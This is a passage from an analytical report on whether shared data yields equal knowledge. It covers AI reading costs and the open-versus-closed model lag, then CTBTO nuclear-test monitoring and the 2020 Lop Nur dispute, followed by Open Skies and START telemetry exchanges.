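Where no such check exists, an analyst can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 runs about 98 percent. This takes five or 25 times as much computing power as a single run. If the model misreads the document in the same way every time, the extra runs don't improve accuracy.

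### The cost of reading a million documents

Suppose a local newspaper and a government agency each want to analyse a million documents, each 1,500 tokens long, or a little over 1,100 words. A model reading the whole archive once would process 1.5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 75,000 hours, or 37 working years.

The newspaper uses a cheap open-weight model. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at $0.14 per million tokens of input. For the agency, assume a much stronger closed model at $10 per million tokens, which is a round number for illustration and not any company's list price. The costs of input are then:

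| Task | Tokens read | Newspaper, at $0.14 | Agency, at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every document once | 1.5 billion | $210 | $15,000 |
| Read every document five times | 7.5 billion | $1,050 | $75,000 |
| Compare each document with ten likely matches | 30 billion | $4,200 | $300,000 |
| Compare every possible pair | 1,500 trillion | $210 million | $15 billion |

If the model also writes 300 tokens about each document, and output costs five times as much per token as input, the cost of a single pass doubles to $420 for the newspaper and $30,000 for the agency. Models that reason at length before answering can cost far more.

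The newspaper's model is also weaker than the best open models, which cost much more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that leading open models cost 30 to 60 percent as much as closed models that score two or three points higher on a common index. Based on the agency's assumed price, running the first task on a leading open model would cost $4,500 to $9,000. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, but these figures come from published scores and prices.

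Almost any organisation can therefore afford a single pass, which was not true when people had to do the reading. Money matters more when the findings depend on links between documents, as in Geer's data fusion. Even then, comparing every pair is too expensive for nearly everyone, so both parties need a way to select likely matches first. A newspaper with a good method could spend $4,200 and find links that an agency with a bad method misses.

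### Cheap ability and a lasting lead

Any given level of AI ability becomes cheap and widely available within months, but by then the leading developers have something better. According to SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, after developers of closed models had moved on to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. An open model, DeepSeek V3, matched GPT-4o that December.

Mozilla's figures show how open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the difference in the length of tasks they can complete grows. The figures come from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the leading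 closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the leading open model can complete tasks of about seven hours. If the lag stays the same until the closed model reaches 48 hours, the open model will reach about 28, and the difference will have grown from five hours to 20.

For tasks with a ceiling, the spread of cheap models matters more. If a six-hour analysis is enough to tell whether a company's accounts add up, both models can do it, and a better one adds little. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, which includes much routine reading of records. A weaker party that needs only absolute knowledge can wait a few months for better cheap models and then return to the same archive. Everyone else can do the same, which threatens people whose privacy depends on the archive being hard to read. Even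 if today's cheap models can't identify the people in anonymised interviews, the interviews will still be online when better models arrive.

A lead in models matters more in races, where the benefit depends on being ahead of others. The party with the best model can analyze each new disclosure first, and a finding that is worthless after a week is no use to a party that must wait four months for the necessary model. Even if both parties have the same model, the one with more hardware can run more agents and finish sooner.

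Open models may eventually catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Other evidence shows little sign that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In Raschka's series, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

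## Nuclear test monitoring: shared data, separate national analysis

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and its monitoring system offers the same data to every state that has signed it. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications according to a July 2026 factsheet from CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the monitoring. It is still not in force because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In the meantime, the monitoring system runs provisionally.

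This comes close to mutual transparency among governments. Eighty-nine countries host the sensors, including the United States, Russia and China, and a signatory can search the records for explosions in any of them. The data are also small by AI standards. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average of 36 gigabytes of data and finished products a day, so an ordinary laptop could hold weeks of it. If some states learn more than others from these records, a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the main reason.

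### From sensor to bulletin

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025. Over half of the stations are seismic and record waves travelling through the ground. Others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 will sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also test for radioactive gases.

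Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. Many are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area. Adding up the sensors' records strengthens a real signal more than it strengthens random noise, and the gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors. An array of 16 sensors can therefore detect signals up to four times weaker than a single sensor can, though the gain is somewhat smaller in practice.

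The stations send their records to the International Data Centre in Vienna, with time stamps and digital signatures that let recipients check that nobody has altered them. Software there first searches each station's record separately. It compares the average size of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and logs a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold. It then works out from the arrival times which signals at different stations came from the same source. CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a guide to the centre's work, gives the timetable for what states receive:

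| When | What states receive | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the event | First list of events, from the primary seismic stations and the ocean stations | Software |
| 4 hours | Second list, adding auxiliary seismic stations and low-frequency sound | Software |
| 6 hours | Third list, adding data that arrived late | Software |
| Within 2 days | Reviewed Event Bulletin | Human analysts |
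| About 3 days after collection of an air sample | Reviewed radionuclide report | Human analysts |

The analysts who write the bulletin correct the software's list and add events it missed. About 60 percent of the bulletin's events start from the third automatic list, and the analysts find the rest in other ways, including searches from scratch. An event needs signals from at least three stations to be included in the bulletin, according to *International Data Centre* (2012), a study of what the bulletin leaves out.

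Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but they can't reliably show that it was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gases can confirm that it was, but they may take days or weeks to reach a station, and a deep test may release none. When a station detects some, analysts use weather data to trace where the air could have come from.

The treaty leaves signatories, not the centre, to make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. They receive the raw data as well as the centre's lists and bulletins. Every signatory therefore has the same initial analysis, and states with the capacity can also analyse the data themselves.

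For large explosions, the shared analysis in the bulletin is enough, even for a state with no seismologists. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) compares North Korea's first and last announced tests. The first, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.08, and the centre used data from 22 stations to locate it within an area of 880 square kilometres. The much larger test in 2017 had a magnitude of 6.07, and data from 189 stations narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres.

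The centre can also correct false alarms. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, rejected claims on social media that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. This gave Iran's neighbours an answer without each of them needing its own team of experts.

### States that cannot use the data

A government benefits little from its right to the data if it has never opened an account. In August 2025, CTBTO reported about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states. The other 34 of the 187 signatories at the time, or 18 percent, had no access. Some of the 153 states with access made little use of the data.

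To analyse the data for itself, a state needs a national data centre. This is usually an existing institution, such as an earthquake service or a radiation agency, whose staff know how to read the records. The 34 states without access to the data cannot have a working centre, so at least that many lack one. CTBTO's document does not name these states, but its aid programme gives a fair idea of who they are, since it sends equipment mainly to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons, are a separate case because they have not signed the treaty and so have no right to the data.

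CTBTO launched the National Data Centres for All programme in 2022. By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated their accounts, 17 had set up or revived a national data centre, and 19 had received computer equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres in 2025, and CTBTO staff installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen under the programme that year. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* also describes courses in Vienna that trained participants from countries such as Bolivia, Mauritania and Myanmar to read seismic records and measurements of radioactive particles.

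New centres can use a free software package that the CTBTO calls "NDC in a box". It includes a program for examining seismic events by hand, as well as tools for combining the shared data with records from a country's own stations.

These figures count accounts, computers and courses, not how many of the 17 centres could now dispute a large state's reading of a faint signal. CTBTO is still assessing how much the new centres use the data. Someone who has taken a short course can probably check that an event in the bulletin is real, but would need much more experience to argue about whether a weak signal came from an explosion.

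The stronger states have also helped by giving away software. The United States is donating software that it is developing for its own national data centre, and the Vienna centre uses it as the basis for its new system. Experts from 25 national centres have tested the part that analysts use. Norway and France have contributed software too. Analysts in small states increasingly use the same program as American analysts, though this doesn't give them the same skill.

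People outside government see much less of the data. Researchers can apply for free access to selected data, and 60 users in 13 countries had it at the end of 2025. Journalists and campaign groups checking a government's claim usually have to rely on public earthquake records or an institute with access.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

In February 2026, a public dispute began over a signal so faint that the bulletin had not listed it. On February 6, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of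 tons of TNT and had hidden its testing through "decoupling", which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

Floyd responded on the day of DiNanno's speech that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. In the same statement (CTBTO, 2026), he put the system's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

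On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw placed it at the Lop Nur test site in western China, about 720 kilometres from the station, and said there was very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion. ThePrint identifies the station as PS23, which belongs to the shared network.

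The same day, in a second statement from CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. The coordinates in the statement are about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the 500-tonne limit, and Floyd said these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

Floyd first reported nothing and then reported two events. The statements are compatible, although Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason for the change unclear. The first statement was about events that looked like nuclear tests, and the second was about anything that happened at one particular minute. Yeaw had made that minute public by then, and one minute of a record is much easier to examine closely than a whole day.

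NORSAR, a seismology foundation that also serves as Norway's national data centre, published its own analysis on February 19. It had found a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nur, with strong compressional waves, which push and pull rock along their direction of travel, relative to shear waves, which move it from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and tends to produce mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces more shear waves. The ratio therefore fitted an explosion, but NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place".

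NORSAR estimated that the signal corresponded to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that a magnitude of 2.75 might mean tens of tons, as Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports. These figures assume that no cavity muffled the blast. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If that happened here, NORSAR's range would become:

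3 × 20 = 60 tonnes at the low end, and 15 × 40 = 600 tonnes at the high end

The upper part of this range fits the tests of hundreds of tons that DiNanno said China was preparing. But the signal also fits a small earthquake or a 10-tonne explosion without a cavity.

Other evidence has not settled the question. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Rodgers and Bermudez examined satellite images that neither supported nor disproved the allegation. They also found no seismic event at the site on that date in several geological databases, which suggests that an outsider could have followed little of this dispute without the restricted data. Osugi noted in 2026 that nobody had announced detecting radioactive material.

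The two governments were still discussing the matter in the autumn. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September *Wall Street Journal* report on quiet talks about China's growing arsenal, amid American doubts about its compliance with the test ban. On September 30 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting the kind of test that the United States alleges China has conducted.

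### Searching by shape

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) searched the shared archive for what the bulletin had missed around that date. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, also known as template matching. This method looks for a known waveform shape, even in a record where the shaking is no stronger than usual, while the ordinary detector responds to the strength of the shaking.

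The template is the record of an earlier event at the same station. Two events close to each other send their waves through almost the same rock, so they leave similar traces, much as two people who shout from the same spot in a canyon get similar echoes. A computer slides the template along the new record and calculates at each position how well the two match:

C = Σ xᵢtᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ tᵢ²)

The t values are the template, and the x values are an equally long stretch of the new record. C is 1 if the shapes are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

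A simplified example shows why this works on signals weaker than the noise. Suppose every value in the template is +1 or −1, and the record contains random noise with a typical size of 1 plus a copy of the template at one-tenth of its original size. The copy raises the average energy by only 1 percent (1² + 0.1² = 1.01), so an ordinary detector would almost certainly miss it.

The analyst then multiplies each value in the record by the matching value in the template and adds up the results. The hidden copy adds 0.1 every time. The noise adds positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of values. After 100 values, the copy's total is 10 and the noise's is typically about 10 as well. After 2,500 values, the copy's total is 250, about five times the noise's typical total of 50.

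Kitov confirms that this method can find a signal one-tenth the size of computer-generated noise. Detection is harder in real ground noise because it includes waves from other small events that resemble the template. He still estimates that the method lowers the detection threshold by about an order of magnitude.

The method has a good record in tests at the Vienna centre. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), by Kitov and two co-authors, used it to look for aftershocks of a 2008 earthquake in western China and found many that the bulletin had missed, with a success rate of about 93 percent. In one failure, three Nordic stations jointly produced a false aftershock because they were close together and in line with the main earthquake. The 2012 study estimated that the bulletin misses between 50 and 70 percent of events. *Remote monitoring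 of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) used only two stations, one in Russia and one in South Korea, to find a magnitude 2.1 event after North Korea's test of September 9, 2016.

For the Lop Nur dispute, Kitov searched for events in a region of western China and its surroundings from June 21 to 23, 2020, using 76 earlier events as templates. The official bulletin lists one event there in that time, with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for a possible hidden test. Template matching produced 30 candidates, with 12 on each of the first two days and six on the third. One corresponds to the event in the bulletin, so 29 are new.

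Software produced all 30 events, and no analyst has reviewed them. Some would probably fail a review. If the bulletin usually misses 50 to 70 percent of events, there should be one or two unlisted events for each listed one, but the software found 29 for a single listed event. The gap is large, though three days is too short a period to conclude much from it, and the bulletin may well miss a larger share of events in this region, where Kitov estimates it is complete only above magnitude 4. The method also placed the one confirmed event fairly far from its official location.

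Most of the candidates are probably not nuclear tests. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Universal Time, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov takes the timing as a hint that most come from open-pit mines and other industry.

The study also does not test Yeaw's claim directly. Kitov had only the date from news reports, so he searched three days, and he does not single out the signal at 09:18. His search covers the right time and place, but the method may be poorly suited to this signal for two reasons. It requires enough reliable stations to have recorded an event, and the 09:18 signal seems to have been clear at only one station. It also needs a template from a nearby event, within several kilometres for stations in the same region. Kitov's templates come from a catalogue that starts in 2003, after China's last acknowledged test in 1996, so he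 was searching for a possible nuclear test with records of earthquakes and, probably, mine blasts.

At least some states have better templates. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) counts ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Liang quotes a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that templates from known test sites may let the shared network detect underground explosions of a few tons or less. A government that kept good recordings of those ten tests could use them to search the shared archive for something Kitov's templates would miss, even though its raw data about 2020 would be the same as everyone else's.

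### Better analysis or secret information

Kitov's result supports the basic objection to equal access, because someone with a better method can find up to 30 events in an archive where a reader of the bulletin finds one. But Kitov and others have published the method in detail, and the shared analysis is slowly adopting the methods of the best analysts. CTBTO is preparing software that uses the published method to compare new events with old ones when a state asks for expert analysis. In 2025 the member states also approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' daily review, and agreed that authorised users should receive its list of events.

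The US accusation is harder to explain by superior analysis. Within two days of Yeaw naming the time and the station, the Norwegian foundation NORSAR reported a signal with some features of an explosion. Here, checking was easier than finding. NORSAR could confirm that the signal existed, even if it would never have picked out that minute from years of records. The remaining disagreement was over what had caused the signal.

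More computing power might not help much with that question. If an earthquake and an explosion could both have produced a weak signal recorded at a single station, no method can tell them apart from that record alone. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group suggests that AI may be one reason the event drew attention again, but offers this as a guess. A new technique could explain how American analysts noticed the signal, but it would not easily explain why they were so much surer of its cause than NORSAR was.

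The US claim of a Chinese nuclear test may draw on secret intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) describes DiNanno's announcement as the disclosure of a major US intelligence finding. Parts of it are unlikely to have come from seismic data, such as the yields China was planning for future tests and its reasons for concealing past ones. Yeaw said he had looked at "additional data", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), but declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the claim might be based on secret intelligence.

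The United States also suspected China before the disputed event. In August 2019, ten months earlier, the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. Earlier suspicion strongly affects how an analyst reads an ambiguous signal. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a wave ratio like the one NORSAR measured is three times as likely after an explosion as after an earthquake. Two analysts could both interpret it correctly and still disagree. One who started with a 1 percent suspicion of a test would raise it to about 3 percent, while one who had secret reports and started at 50 percent would raise it to 75 percent.

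This makes the dispute weak evidence that unequal analytic capacity defeats mutual transparency. If American confidence rests on secret reports, the inequality is in intelligence collection. If it rests on a better reading of the shared data, the United States could publish its method and let other states repeat it, which would do it much less harm than revealing a spy or an intercepted message. Secret reports would therefore better explain its reluctance to say what else it has. The United States may also have little more to reveal, and Yeaw may have overstated what the signal shows.

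Missing records also hurt everyone who uses the shared archive, but a state with its own sensors can fill some of the gaps. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish think tank PISM, notes that the US government said in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Stations inside China would be among the most useful for this event. Even without interference, the primary seismic stations delivered only about 88 percent of their data in 2024.

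The analytic gap may grow because of differences in background knowledge. American scientists knew the exact size and position of the September 30 tunnel explosion, so they can use it to learn what a muffled explosion looks like. According to the Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the Energy Department said it aimed to improve the United States' own ability to detect low-yield tests. If the department publishes the measurements, analysts in Norway or Japan could use them as well. Otherwise, Americans will learn more than others from the next faint signal from Lop Nur, even though they all have identical records.

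The United States does not appear to have gained any power over China from the shared data so far. The accusation did not persuade NORSAR or CTBTO, and China rejected it. President Trump had announced in October 2025, three months before DiNanno's speech, that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. American officials may already have known of the signal, but Washington did not need a public finding to make the announcement. The talks reported in September also depend on the United States' status as a nuclear power. Norway could not have pressed China in the same way if it had made the same discovery.

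The treaty would narrow that difference if it were in force. A state could then ask China for clarification, directly or through CTBTO, and could request an on-site inspection by an international team. An inspection would help weaker states most, because physical evidence of a nuclear explosion is much less open to argument than the ratio of waves at one station. Countries could also give notice of chemical explosions larger than 300 tonnes, so fewer harmless signals would raise suspicion. But these procedures are unavailable because nine states, including China and the United States, refuse to ratify the treaty.

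This case probably does not meet the test for one-sided surveillance. The United States may have read one faint signal better than others did, but nobody has shown that it regularly learns things about China from the shared archive that China, Russia or Norway could not learn about the United States. States with no access are in a weaker position because they depend on the centre in Vienna for almost everything they know about nuclear tests, and the centre's funding is under pressure. CTBTO's members agreed in late 2025 to freeze its budget for two years without allowing for inflation, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring. Somalia, unlike the United States, could not fall back on its own sensors and analysts if the common system got worse.

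## Open Skies and START: sharing the means of reading the data

The Vienna centre gives small states a common analysis to fall back on. Two other arms-control systems had no such centre, so each government had to read the shared data itself, and the drafters had governments share some of the means of reading it. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members could photograph one another's territory from the air with cameras that any of them could buy. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, each side gave the other recordings of its missile tests and the information needed to decode them.

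### Cameras that every member could buy

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), a member may send an unarmed aircraft over another member's territory, up to a yearly quota. It must give 72 hours' notice, but its route can cover any point in the country. The Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that this notice gives the host time to suspend sensitive military exercises.

The treaty limits how sharp the pictures can be. Ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate, can be no finer than 30 centimetres for film and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Any camera takes sharper pictures from lower down, so each one also has a minimum height. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve about 15 from 1,500, so the host may forbid its use below its minimum height.

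Open Skies members may use only sensors that all of them can buy commercially. Each member may help certify a type of aircraft and its sensors before the first observation flight, so it can confirm that nobody has a better camera than the rules allow.

Every member also has a right to copies of the data from any flight, including flights it took no part in. The observing state sends all members a report within seven days, so they know what they can request. The copies must be made directly from the original, because a copy of a copy would lose detail. Members pay for the copies, according to a May 1993 report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee.

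The right to buy pictures from other states' flights helped small states most. In the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, the first allocation of flights over Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota, adds up to 28 a year. The United States had eight of these flights, while Denmark and Poland had one each. If every state used its full allocation, Poland could fly once and buy the pictures from the other 27 flights.

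The equal sensors were a concession to eastern Europe. NATO had first proposed that participating countries could use any imaging sensors and that each alliance would decide how to share the results among its own members. The United States feared that Warsaw Pact countries would use Western pictures to work out what observers could see, and then hide their equipment better. But the eastern European governments could no longer depend on Moscow for sensors, nor did they want to, and they insisted on having the same ones as everyone else. Western export controls still covered the best equipment, so equality also limited the sensors NATO could use. The committee reports that an American defence agency had to develop a radar with resolution poor enough to qualify for export.

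The negotiators set the 30-centimetre limit so that an analyst could tell a tank from a truck, but not one model of tank from another. Soviet military officials knew that American satellites took sharper pictures, but they did not want every member to have pictures that good.

The cap probably narrowed the gap in analysis as well as in equipment. A trained person with a good print can count tanks, and computing cannot reliably recover details the camera never recorded. A stronger analyst could still do more with the whole collection, for example by comparing hundreds of flights to see which units had moved.

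### Who gained from the flights

American officials expected other countries to gain more than the United States. The chief US negotiator told the committee that the great majority of members, which had no reconnaissance satellites, would gain the most information. The committee expected the flights to give the United States "little of value" in information, at least at first. It thought Russia, which also had satellites, might learn something new about the United States from only some of the sensors.

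The United States benefited mainly from being free to show the pictures to others. A government that shares a satellite image may reveal how good its satellites are, but it could use an Open Skies photograph in a negotiation or to brief foreign inspectors.

The United States had more analysts than most members, but the committee found that any money or staff for reading the pictures would have to come from other intelligence work. Officials thought the cost might exceed the value of the data. Russian film might also not fit American equipment. A party with great analytic capacity may leave shared data largely unread if it has better data of its own.

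American skill could still matter before a flight. The Defense Nuclear Agency was developing software to plan routes that would get the most from each mission, and to track other countries' planned flights over the United States. Better route planning can give one state much more valuable pictures than another with identical cameras and the same number of flights.

All of this was a forecast, made almost nine years before the treaty entered into force on January 1, 2002, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research group. Still, it suggests that the large inequality between the United States and a country like Poland was in how much data each could collect. The United States knew more about Russia because it had satellites, and it would have known more even if both countries had been equally good at reading the shared photographs.

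In 2016 Russia asked to replace film with digital sensors on one of its Open Skies aircraft, and the United States authorised the aircraft that June. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supports arms control, critics argued that the change would let Russia gather more precise intelligence than other members. The Center says such upgrades mostly change the recording medium and add no new capability. That is right about resolution, since the cap stayed the same. But software can search a digital file immediately, while film has to be scanned first, so the change could have helped whichever members had the best software.

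### Decoding a missile test

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. These signals are called telemetry. The other side can pick them up with its own antennas, but it may miss part of the flight, and the tester can encrypt the signals.

START I dealt with both problems. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gave the tester 65 days to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. Neither side could encrypt data about how the rocket stages worked, or about the dispenser, the section that releases the warheads. They could encrypt data only from the front section after it had separated from the rest of the missile, and only in tests of retired missile types and in two tests a year of one existing type.

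Even an unencrypted tape is a long string of ones and zeros, so the tester also had to supply "interpretive data". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that telemetry systems group bits into words and words into frames. The interpretive data included the length of each word, the number of words in a frame, the position of each measurement and the method of writing negative numbers.

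Suppose a tape contains the ten-bit word 0110010000. Read in the usual order, it is the number 400. If each unit stands for 0.1 metres per second squared, the missile was accelerating at 40 metres per second squared. If the reader wrongly assumes that the least significant digit comes first, the same word becomes 38, or an acceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared. Without a label, the reader would not know that the word referred to acceleration.

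The measurements that mattered most to the treaty were the acceleration of the stages and the dispenser, the times when they separated, and when the missile released its warheads. The tester also had to supply the labels and conversion factors for these measurements. It had to provide a finished acceleration profile too, with at least five readings a second and, where possible, a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared.

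An acceleration profile helps an analyst work out how much a missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. Take a dispenser with a mass of 2,000 kilograms and an engine that pushes with a force of 4,000 newtons. Ignoring gravity, its acceleration is force divided by mass:

4,000 / 2,000 = 2 metres per second squared

If it then drops a 400-kilogram warhead, the same engine has less mass to push:

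4,000 / 1,600 = 2.5 metres per second squared

The jump of 0.5 is at least five times the required precision, so the release would be easy to see. The party receiving the profile could also check it against the tapes, and the tapes against any broadcasts that party had picked up itself.

Each side also supplied the other with machines to play the tapes. The provider paid for the equipment and its installation, while the recipient paid for any training and spare parts it asked for. The United States added a telemetry receiver and related electronics "as a matter of goodwill". The list of American equipment also includes a Panasonic video recorder. The machines came with technical manuals, but neither side had to translate them.

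The two sides were still settling details years later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annex to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XVI* (1997) specified that the United States would describe the position and encoding of every measurement that took up more than one data word. A reader who did not know that a number continued in another word would misread it, however powerful their computer.

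Interpretive data add usable information in the same way as the extra column in the two-coin example, by putting the answer into a form that a weaker analyst can use. START I probably did more than Open Skies to narrow the analytic gap, at least for acceleration and warhead releases.

Under START, most other measurements came with a position and an encoding but no name, so an experienced missile engineer could guess what more of them were than a novice could. Neither side had to make any particular measurement. The exchange was also closed to states outside the treaty, such as Britain and France, because they had no right to the tapes and no party could publish another's data.

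### New START shares less

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the telemetry exchange but narrowed it. Under its telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, the two governments had to agree on how much telemetry to exchange, up to a limit of five launches a year. The testing country could not encrypt telemetry it might have to hand over from a launch it might share, but it could hide the signals from any other launch however it liked. The exchange excluded data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles.

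The tester also had to share less interpretive data. It still had to describe how the bits formed words and frames, but the annex did not require names, conversion factors or an acceleration profile. A reader could learn that a word had the value 400 without learning whether this was an acceleration or a temperature. Someone who had studied many missile tests might work this out, for example by noticing that the value jumped whenever a stage separated. The narrower exchange therefore gave a greater advantage to the side with better analysts.

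The reduction had a reason unrelated to that advantage. START I limited the total weight that missiles could carry, while New START did not, so the two governments no longer needed telemetry to check the main limits.

| Treaty | What members had in common | What stayed unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Open Skies | Permitted sensors, a role in certifying them, a right to copies | Satellites, image analysts, software, number of flights |
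| START I | Tapes, playback machines, formats, labels for the key measurements | Missile expertise, computing power, other intelligence |
| New START | Recordings of some launches, formats, a right to buy playback equipment | The same as START I, plus the ability to identify unlabelled measurements |

### How the treaties ended

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave Open Skies, and it left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, quoted in The Moscow Times (2020), accused Russia of violating the treaty for years and of blocking flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic. He also said that Moscow appeared to use the imagery to help plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe.

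The complaint about Kaliningrad is about collection, and the one about targeting is about how Russia might use the pictures. Pompeo did not say that Russia was better at reading them. Members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes, but it would be very hard to prove that a military planner had never looked at it. The 1993 Senate report warned that the flights could supply radar data useful for targeting.

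Unequal benefit may still have made it easier for the United States to leave Open Skies. It had its own satellites, so it gave up little information by withdrawing, while its allies without satellites had more to lose. But American officials had known this since the negotiations, and the country had stayed in the treaty anyway, so the unequal benefit is unlikely to have been the main cause of the withdrawal. It does point to a weakness of equalising with a cap, since the strongest member has the least reason to stay.

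Russia left in December 2021. Its foreign ministry said that the American exit had upset the balance of interests among the members. Russia had asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to the United States, and said it had not received the assurances it wanted. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while the United States might still see pictures from flights over Russia. Russia was complaining about unequal benefit, but the inequality was again in access to data.

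Russia made a similar argument about New START. In August 2022 it suspended inspections of its nuclear sites, saying that Western travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States and so gave the United States a one-sided advantage. It suspended participation in the whole treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, but they could have kept to its limits voluntarily. Putin offered to do so for a year if the United States did the same. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington instead wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do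 anything drastic for six months.

Russian officials blame the United States for the outcome. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report from Russian state media, quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, as saying Washington had declared that it now had a free hand to act from a position of strength. The final dispute was about limits on weapons and which countries they should cover. Neither Gatilov's complaint nor the reported American wish to include China concerns who could read telemetry better.

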